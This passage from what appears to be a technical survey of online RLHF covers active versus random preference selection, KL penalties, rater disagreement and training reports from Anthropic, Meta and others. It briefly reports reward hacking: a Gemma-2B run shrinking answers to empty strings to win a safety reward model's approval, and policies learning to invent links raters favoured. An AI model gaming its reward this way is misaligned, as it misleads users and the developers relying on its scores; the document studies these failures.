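| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1 ± 1.2 | 66.4 ± 1.0 |
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B | GPT-5-mini | 68.5 ± 2.2 | 65.1 ± 3.1 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7 ± 0.1 | 49.0 ± 0.9 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 58.1 ± 2.7 | 51.6 ± 1.4 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-nano | 53.4 ± 1.3 | 49.1 ± 1.5 |

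Random selection beat active selection in all six comparisons. On the instruction task, active selection left the 7B model about where it started, at 50%. A plausible reason is that the rule picks the pairs with the largest margin under the policy's own implied reward. At the first step π equals π0, so every margin is zero and the rule can't rank the pairs. Later it picks pairs whose winner the policy already predicts. The DPO gradient is proportional to the probability the policy gives to the outcome that contradicts the label. When the label confirms a prediction with a margin of 3.5, that probability is 3%, so the label barely changes the model.

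Across the 27 combinations of task, model and judge, random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 and active selection in 10. Many of the averages for reward-model judges are unreliable because individual runs collapsed. In one setting, the score on general-knowledge benchmarks changed by −9.4 points with a standard deviation of 18.9. Three runs would give numbers like these if one lost about 30 points and the other two lost nothing.

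Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may protect fragile models from collapse. With Gemma-2B on harmlessness, benchmark accuracy fell by 10 and 12 points under two of the reward models when selection was random, but hardly fell when it was active. On the instruction task, though, accuracy also fell by more than nine points with active selection in three of the six settings with reward models. Three seeds are too few to estimate how often runs collapse.

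They also report that a cycle of selecting, labelling and updating took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds without. They consider this twentyfold overhead a strong argument against selection, but at $2 per GPU-hour the extra time costs about ten cents per cycle, which is cheap if a cycle yields a batch of labels from paid annotators. Their finding that the selected labels were no better is a stronger argument.

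### Choosing prompts

Evidence on prompt selection is limited. The most direct test is in AERO, where choosing prompts by disagreement did better than a random control that sent the same share of prompts to the accurate annotator. Oh et al. choose prompts and response pairs together, so a bad rule for pairs could hide the benefit of a good rule for prompts. Asghari et al. and Melikidze et al. choose only pairs and leave prompt selection to future work.

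Prompt selection also changes the objective. J averages over a fixed distribution of prompts, but a learner that trains mostly on prompts with varied answers optimizes for a different distribution. A developer could correct for this by weighting each prompt by the inverse of its selection probability, as long as that probability is never zero.

### Why the results conflict

The sharpest conflict is between results for two nearly identical rules. InfoMax and the rule of Asghari and colleagues both select for the least certain win rate, but InfoMax did worse than random selection in DPO, while the other rule is part of the method with the largest reported gain.

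The two experiments use the labels differently. In DPO, the labelled pair is also the training example. InfoMax mostly selected answers from small, erratic models, so its winners scored 3.67 on average and DPO trained the model to imitate mediocre answers. Asghari and colleagues use labels to train a reward model, which then scores other responses. For every labelled pair, the policy also trains on three pairs judged only by the reward model, each made up of the responses with the highest and lowest estimated rewards. Their system asks annotators to label uncertain pairs but trains the policy mostly on pairs with a wide gap in estimated reward, which fits both the results of Zhao and Jun and those of Melikidze and colleagues. In Asghari and colleagues' tests, methods without a reward model were not competitive.

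Oh and colleagues argue that their result arises because a model with strong pre-training already gives varied and sensible answers, so random pairs are informative. To get an upper bound on what selection adds, suppose the informative kind of answer has probability p under the current model and the selection rule always recognizes it among 16 candidates.

| Probability p | Appears in a random pair | Appears among 16 candidates | Ratio |
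|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | Nearly 100% | 1.3 |
| 10% | 19% | 81% | 4.3 |
| 1% | 2% | 15% | 7.5 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.16% | 8.0 |

Selection helps little when good answers are common. When they are very rare, it finds them at most eight times as often as a random pair does, so almost every prompt still lacks one. Only changing what the model generates can help in that case. Selection from the model's own answers should therefore help most with good answers that the model gives perhaps once in 10 to 100 attempts. This limit does not apply in the same way to the experiment of Melikidze and colleagues, because the candidates come from other models.

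Asghari and colleagues use the same model as annotator and scorer, which may inflate their gains, but this cannot explain all of the disagreement. Melikidze and colleagues score their models on separate benchmarks. Oh and colleagues describe a separate scorer in one place, but in another they say the same judge annotates and scores. When GPT-5 did both on the instruction task, active selection still lost.

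Such a scorer can fail badly. In one run, they trained Gemma-2B on labels from Beaver-7B, a reward model for safety. Within 500 steps, the average answer shrank from 206 characters to zero, while the win rate according to Beaver rose above 70%.

### Comparison with the theorem for greedy sampling

Drawing random pairs from the current model is close to greedy sampling, for which Wu and colleagues proved logarithmic regret without an exploration bonus. Their theorem is consistent with the success of random selection in Oh and colleagues' experiments. It is also consistent with the advantage of Asghari and colleagues' exploring method, because it allows greedy sampling to be slower by a constant factor, and the constant in the bound is far larger than ten.

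Neither experiment tests the theorem. Oh and colleagues draw both responses from the current model instead of drawing one from π0, and they update on the newest batch instead of refitting to all labels. Their list of training settings omits the penalty weight, so we cannot tell how large e^η would be. Asghari and colleagues change the reference policy during training, so they do not optimize J.

The experiments also measure win rates, which can rise while J falls. Suppose the starting model π0 gives an empty answer once in a million attempts, and a policy that always gives one wins 70% of comparisons against π0. Under Bradley–Terry, that win rate corresponds to a reward advantage of about 0.85. The policy's KL divergence from π0 is 13.8, so at η = 10 the penalty is 1.38 and J falls by 0.53. At η = 50 the penalty is only 0.28, so J rises by 0.57, and J computed with Beaver's rewards would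 not reveal the failure either.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A single model and a fixed number of labels would be enough if the experiment varied one factor at a time. For each prompt, the researchers would draw a thousand answers from π0 and use the gold model to estimate how often π0 gives a good answer. They would group the prompts by that rate, from 50% to less than 0.1%, and train at η = 2, 10 and 50 with a fixed π0. If strong pre-training explains the success of random pairs, active selection should help little on the easy prompts and more on those with rates between 1% and 10%. On the hardest prompts, only bonuses that change what the model generates should help.

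To test whether the learning method matters, one experiment would run each selection rule twice on the same candidates, once with DPO on the labelled pairs and once with a reward model that also scores unlabelled ones. Choosing uncertain pairs should help in the second case and may hurt in the first. To test the uncertainty estimates, another run would choose the pairs on which the learner's reward model is furthest from the gold model. A real learner has no access to the gold model, but this run would show roughly how much better estimates could improve the results. If it does not beat random selection, better ensembles are unlikely to help.

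Each trained model would need two scores, one from the annotator and one from a different gold model, with people checking a sample. Researchers would also record the average of log(π/π0) on the model's own answers, so that they could compute J from the gold reward. Three seeds are too few, because if the standard deviation across runs is two points, detecting a two-point difference in win rate with 80% probability at the 5% significance level takes about 16 runs per method.

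## Published training practice compared with the assumptions

The experiments in the last two sections used models in place of people so that researchers could change one factor at a time. Developers training a model for release often use real annotators, but they change the data, model size and settings together, and they mostly describe the runs that worked. Their technical reports reliably document what they did but are weak evidence that another choice would have been worse.

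The reports have also become less informative. Chalkidis (2025, *Decoding Alignment*) checked the published documents for GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen against ten questions, such as who the annotators were and how the developers used their labels. Most of the detailed answers came from documents published in 2022 and 2023. For Claude 4 and GPT-5, Chalkidis found nothing on how the developers used human data, or whether they used any. The best-documented cases of online RLHF are therefore more than three years old.

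### Weekly updates at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes training a 52-billion-parameter model. Crowdworkers chatted with it and, at each turn, chose which of two responses to continue with. The team first collected 86,000 comparisons of responses from the starting model. In 42,000 of these, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers. The team then collected 54,000 comparisons of best-of-n responses, usually with n = 16. Finally, it deployed newly trained models about once a week for five weeks and collected 22,000 more comparisons, 14% of the total across all three stages.

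Each week the team trained a model from the same starting point on all the data collected so far. This closely matches the batch setting of Xiong and colleagues, including the fixed reference. The team had no exploring policy, but it deployed several snapshots of the model at once because it worried that reinforcement learning reduces the variety of responses.

In a controlled test, the team also trained two models with the same settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One model used only the earliest data, and the other used equal parts of the earliest, best-of-n and weekly data. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model. The result supports collecting labels on responses from better models, but only a third of the second dataset came from the weekly rounds. The team thinks its crowdworkers probably improved during the project, which would favor the later data.

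Meta's report on *Llama 2* (2023) describes a much larger effort that collected 1,418,091 new comparisons, also in weekly batches. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two variants of the model, and marked how strongly they preferred their choice. The team found it important to collect comparisons from the latest model before each new round, because a reward model loses accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of responses. The team also sampled from both the new model and its predecessor, which resembles Li and Yan's rule of pairing the current policy with the previous one.

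The proofs about hybrid learning assume that old and new labels follow the same preferences. The 1.5 million older comparisons used for Llama 2 fit this assumption only loosely. About 69% of them came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, where the label is which answer got more votes. The Llama 2 team saw no harm from mixing the older comparisons with its own data and kept them.

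The team trained five successive RLHF versions. Until the fourth, it only fine-tuned on best-of-n samples from the latest model, which involves no explicit KL penalty. The third version learned only from samples of the second and became worse at writing rhyming lines, so the team began to include the best samples from all earlier versions. The team judged the decline from its own reading of the outputs, but the pattern fits the concern that errors persist when each round builds only on the last one.

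### Preference data after 2023

Chalkidis found that most alignment training data now comes from models. For Qwen2, Alibaba's team first ran DPO on a fixed dataset, then ran an "online" stage in which a reward model picked the best and worst of Qwen2's own responses and DPO trained on that pair. By Xiong and colleagues' definition, this stage is still offline because no annotator sees the new responses.

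Preference training is now also used before another kind of reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes DPO on pairs with a large difference in quality, followed by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In a comparison on the 7B model, 1,000 steps of that reinforcement learning gave better results after DPO than after supervised fine-tuning alone. The preference pairs did not need to come from the current model for DPO to help.

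### Whether training still uses the KL penalty

The KL penalties stated in four reports span almost the whole range from strong to none, although Zhao and colleagues describe the KL-regularized objective as nearly universal. Four reports are too few to show which choice is common. Two are discussed above. The others are *Magistral* (2025), on a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, and *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on models from a Japanese research project.

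| Training | Method | Reference | Penalty weight | η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | PPO | Starting model | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| Llama 2, 7B and 13B | PPO after best-of-n | Original policy | 0.01 | 100 |
| Llama 2, 34B and 70B | PPO after best-of-n | Original policy | 0.005 | 200 |
| Magistral, 2025 | GRPO | None | 0 | No penalty |
| LLM-jp-4, 2026 | DPO | Supervised fine-tuned model | 0.5 | 2 |

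The values of η are only roughly comparable because Anthropic used reward scores in Bradley–Terry units, while the Llama 2 team rescaled its scores before adding the penalty.

Anthropic's team says its penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary". The KL divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty was less than 0.1 units of reward. A reward difference of 0.1 corresponds to a win rate of 52.5% instead of 50%. If one response scored 0.01 higher than another, a difference no annotator could detect, the Gibbs policy for η = 1,000 would multiply its odds relative to the other by 22,000. Training stopped long before the model came near that policy.

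The point where training stops may matter more than the penalty weight. Anthropic's team observed that the reward score rises roughly in proportion to √KL during training. Gibbs policies behave the same way. If the rewards of π0's responses are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the Gibbs policy with parameter η′ has a KL of η′²s²/2 and raises the average reward by η′s², which equals s·√(2·KL). With s = 1, a KL of 25 gives η′ ≈ 7, and a KL of 100 gives η′ ≈ 14. A run with a nominal η of 1,000 could end up near the best policy for η = 7 if it stopped at a KL of 25.

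The team points out that any small, smooth change to a policy produces a similar relation, so this is only an analogy. But if it holds, the theorems for moderate η may describe such a model better than its nominal setting suggests. The developer would then be setting η through the number of training steps, a variable the theory does not include.

LLM-jp-4 fits the assumptions about the penalty best, with a fixed reference and η = 2. The penalty may still not keep the policy close to π0, because DPO applies it only through the labelled pairs, and the reward difference implied by the labels has no upper limit if the chosen answer always wins.

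Mistral's team removed the penalty because the policy moved far from the reference anyway, and keeping a copy of the reference model in memory to compute the penalty did not seem worthwhile. The type of reward may also matter, because a program that checks answers does not make the errors of a learned reward model. This mostly removes one of the two reasons for a penalty given in the first section. Without the penalty, the guarantees for J no longer apply, and the e^η limit that protects greedy sampling becomes infinite.

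*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) gives contrary evidence. In small tests on models trained from scratch, GRPO without a penalty collapsed when the only reward came at the end of a task, and its error rate rose during training. A penalty prevented this, but it measured distance from the snapshot that had generated the latest samples, not from a fixed π0.

Even GRPO with a fixed reference optimizes something other than J. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that, when the samples are fresh, GRPO's penalty has the gradient of KL(π0‖π), which averages over the reference's responses, instead of KL(π‖π0). If a response counts as a single action, the policy that maximizes reward minus this other penalty is

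π(a) = π0(a) / (η · (λ − R(a))),

where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the three-response example at η = 10, this policy gives the worst response 7% of the time, compared with 0.06% for the Gibbs policy. At η = 2 it gives the best response 44% of the time instead of 21%, and its J is 0.21, where the maximum is 0.28.

GRPO's penalty could even help greedy sampling. For a reward range of 1, a response's probability under the formula never falls below 1/(1 + η) of its probability under π0, or one eleventh at η = 10. The Gibbs policy can lower it by a factor of 22,000, so a learner with GRPO's penalty would find it easier to correct an underestimate. However, GRPO also divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of responses. With right-or-wrong rewards, this makes the penalty about five times weaker on a problem the model solves once in a hundred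 attempts than on one it solves half the time.

### The assumptions one by one

The table compares each assumption with the reports above. It lists the theorems that depend on the assumption most directly.

| Assumption | Theorems that need it | Reported training | What breaks if it fails | Proofs that relax it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts come from a fixed distribution | Nearly all, especially those with few batches | Annotators write prompts in reply to the model | J changes between rounds, and a few batches may not be enough | Batched linear bandits with adversarial prompts, without a penalty |
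| One stable reward lies behind all raters | All theorems with a learned reward | The pool of raters and their instructions change | The fit describes a mixture of raters that shifts over time | Bounds for corrupted labels, whose regret grows with the number of corrupted labels |
| Comparisons follow Bradley–Terry | Xiong and colleagues, XPO, VPO | Teams fit this model but drop weak preferences or add margins | The learned ranking depends on which responses meet | General preferences (Ye and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, Lee and colleagues) |
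| The true reward is in the model class | Nearly all | Neural reward models with about 63% accuracy on hard comparisons | A gap remains however many labels arrive | The 2026 work on misspecified function approximation |
| The eluder dimension is small | KL-UCB, greedy sampling | Networks with billions of weights | The bound exceeds any label budget | Wang and colleagues, at the price of e^(2η) |
| The reward range is bounded | All, often with a range of 1 | Raw or rescaled scores | Constants such as e^B become huge | SE-POPO, and Li and Yan |
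| Fitting and sampling are exact | Most, except Foster and colleagues | PPO stopped early, DPO, best-of-n | The model loses J by an amount nobody measures | SpannerSampling |
| The reference is fixed | All theorems about J | Fixed, moving or absent | The penalty weakens each round, or the policy oscillates | Convergence conditions of Chen, He and colleagues |
| Updates are frequent | KL-UCB, greedy sampling, the exploring algorithm | About five updates | Regret grows like a power of T | The two-batch method, if π0 has good coverage |

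Anthropic's data violates the assumption that prompts come from a fixed distribution. In conversations about helpfulness, crowdworkers continued from the better response, and when trying to provoke harm, they continued from the more harmful one. Later prompts therefore depend on what earlier models produced, so the prompt distribution that J averages over shifts from week to week. For reinforcement learning, Anthropic also added 369,000 prompts written by a language model to 137,000 from its dataset.

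Anthropic published a partial test of the Bradley–Terry assumption. A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons was very well calibrated, with the higher-scored response winning about as often as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. This supports the formula only on average, because calibration would look the same if half the pairs with a predicted win rate of 70% had a true rate of 90% and the other half had 50%. The reward model was also less reliable at high scores, which training pushes the policy toward.

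Llama 2's helpfulness reward model predicted the annotators' choice in 63.2% of held-out helpfulness comparisons. Accuracy was 80.7% when annotators had called their choice "significantly better" and 54.7% when they were unsure. Accuracy was still rising with more data and larger models, so some of the error could still be reduced. These figures don't show how much of the remaining error comes from a poor model class and how much from disagreement among the annotators.

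### Raters who disagree

Raters often disagree in the reports that measure agreement. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons. In the evaluation of Llama 2, three annotators judged each pair, and their agreement was measured with Gwet's AC2, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. The values ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 and were lower when the models compared were similar in quality.

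Disagreement can come from noise, where the same person would answer differently on another day, or from taste, where people have different rewards. Bradley–Terry allows for noise. To separate the two, a developer has to ask the same person twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this with ten participants, who repeated their choices after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. If a person picks one response with probability p each time, 68% agreement corresponds to p = 0.8, or a Bradley–Terry reward difference of 1.4.

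The 68% is close to the 70% agreement between different annotators that Xiong and colleagues cite. If both numbers had come from the same task, noise would explain nearly all the disagreement and differences in taste almost none. But they come from different tasks, and the standard error of the 68% is about five percentage points, so the comparison shows only that agreement between people is weak evidence of whether they share a reward.

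A learner cannot treat differences in taste among raters as extra noise. Suppose 60% of raters prefer response A to B by 2 units of reward, and the other 40% prefer B by 5 units. Each group follows Bradley–Terry exactly. A wins 88% of duels judged by the first group and 0.7% of those judged by the second, so it wins 53% overall. The fitted reward favors A by 0.12, although the average reward favors B by 0.8. The logistic curve flattens at large differences, so the minority's strong preference counts for little more than a moderate one would.

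The model's response to this almost even split depends on η. If π0 gives A and B equally often, the best policy for the fitted reward gives A 56% of the time at η = 2. At η = 100 it gives B about once in 260,000 responses, even though 47% of the labels favored B. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) similarly criticizes training on aggregated labels for rewarding a decisive choice equally whether raters agree or not. Under the KL-regularized theory, weak regularization (large η) makes this problem worse.

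Pooled preferences also make the learned ranking depend on which responses are compared. Suppose 50% of raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, 5% rank them A, C, B, and 45% rank them B, C, A. Then A beats both B and C in 55% of comparisons, and B beats C in 95%. If all pairs are equally common, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first because B wins more often overall. IPO, a method related to DPO that works directly with win rates, also ranks B first when opponents are equally likely. But if C makes up less than 11% of the opponents and A and B share the rest equally, IPO ranks A first.

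Chen, He and colleagues prove that for any fixed distribution of opponents, there are preferences under which one response beats all others but IPO does not rank it first. IPO does rank that response first under some other distribution, but the learner would have to know the preferences to choose that distribution. When preferences follow Bradley–Terry exactly, the ranking is the same for every distribution. In weekly training, the opponents change with every new model, so the top-ranked response can change even if the raters' preferences do not.

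The general preference model avoids this dependence by solving for an equilibrium. In the example, as the penalty weakens, the equilibrium policy gives A almost every time, even though 45% of raters like A least and 95% rank B first or second. Dropping the Bradley–Terry assumption changes which response is favored, but the developer still has to decide whether that response is the right one.

Developers mostly handle disagreement by changing the labels. Anthropic's team removed comparisons with the weakest level of preference. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A, and 60% of A's supporters but only 30% of B's supporters have more than a weak preference. Removing the weak labels raises the share of comparisons A wins from 60% to 75%, and its fitted advantage from 0.41 to 1.10.

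The Llama 2 team instead changed the loss to −log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected) − m), with a larger margin m when annotators had a stronger preference. If raters prefer one response 80% of the time and every label has a margin of 1, the fitted difference is 2.15 instead of 1.39. The team reports that margins made its helpfulness reward model more accurate on clearly different responses. Both changes widen the reward differences, so the same nominal η regularizes those pairs more weakly.

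Better tools can help annotators produce better labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a reward model gained 3.2 points when annotators could use search engines and advanced language models, and 1.1 points when they saw only generated notes on the task and what a good answer needs. The labels may also agree more often, in part because annotators rely on the same tools and can repeat the same mistakes.

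Whether disagreement between annotators counts as an error depends on what the developer asked for. If annotators apply a rubric, deviations from its single intended reward are mistakes. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) instead describes data from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India who gave their own opinions. No single reward describes such data. The theory allows a learner to include the rater's group in the context and learn a separate reward for each group, but the number of comparisons needed would then grow with the number of groups.

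AI judges can hide the issue because they disagree less visibly. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), four AI judges and three people compared a model's responses to 150 prompts before and after training. The AI judges' majority vote favored one version by 95 to 35, with 20 ties. The people's majority vote favored the same version, but only by 76 to 61, and one of the three slightly favored the other. A split at least that wide would occur about one time in five if people had no preference.

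### The best policy for J and the model a developer wants

A learner with no regret in J gives raters what they reward, even if they reward the wrong thing. Anthropic's team told crowdworkers that lying is not helpful but did not expect them to check facts, and the crowdworkers often preferred answers with links that did not work. The theory treats these preferences as part of the true reward R\*, so the policy that maximizes J invents links. Collecting more comparisons from the same people, or exploring better, only teaches the learner this preference more precisely.

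Developers can also collect comparisons in a way that leaves out the behavior they want. When crowdworkers tried to provoke harm, they picked the more harmful response in each pair, so the data showed what to avoid but contained few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. Some of the resulting models told users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure, whereas the developers wanted a model that explains why a request is harmful. In the theory's terms, the labels did not cover the good responses. The usual remedy of sampling more from the current policy would have had little effect, because that policy rarely gave such replies.

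Developers also want a rule for combining goals, which comparisons alone do not supply. Anthropic found that a reward model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, and that one trained only on harmlessness did much worse than chance on helpfulness comparisons. The Llama 2 team trained two reward models and used the safety score whenever a prompt looked risky or the safety score fell below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. The 0.15 threshold caught 55% of unsafe responses, and 89% of the responses it flagged were unsafe.

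This combined reward does not represent any rater's preferences. It also jumps at the threshold, so an error of 0.01 in the safety score can replace one reward with another. The fast rates for J depend on small errors in the reward, but a small error in one component can cause a large error in the combined reward.

The KL penalty does not reliably protect abilities that the developer wants to keep. Zhao and colleagues cite work in which preference training without regularization made models worse at mathematics problems, which supports using some penalty. But J averages the KL over prompts and treats every change in the responses alike. Suppose one prompt in a thousand asks for a rhyming poem, and training moves the model by a KL of 10 on those prompts. The average KL rises by 0.01, so at η = 100 the penalty rises by 0.0001, which is too little to prevent the change. A developer who cares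 about rhymes has to add prompts and labels that cover them, or test for them separately.

The Llama 2 team uses the KL penalty to keep training stable and reduce reward hacking, so it treats the penalty as a safeguard. It chose among models by their reward scores, then had people judge the main versions on more than 4,000 prompts, and neither step subtracts the KL. For such a team, a theorem about the true reward of the final model would be more relevant than one about J. The closest results are SE-POPO's guarantee without a penalty and Kang's bound for a system that always gives its top response. Both assume that the raters share one reward.
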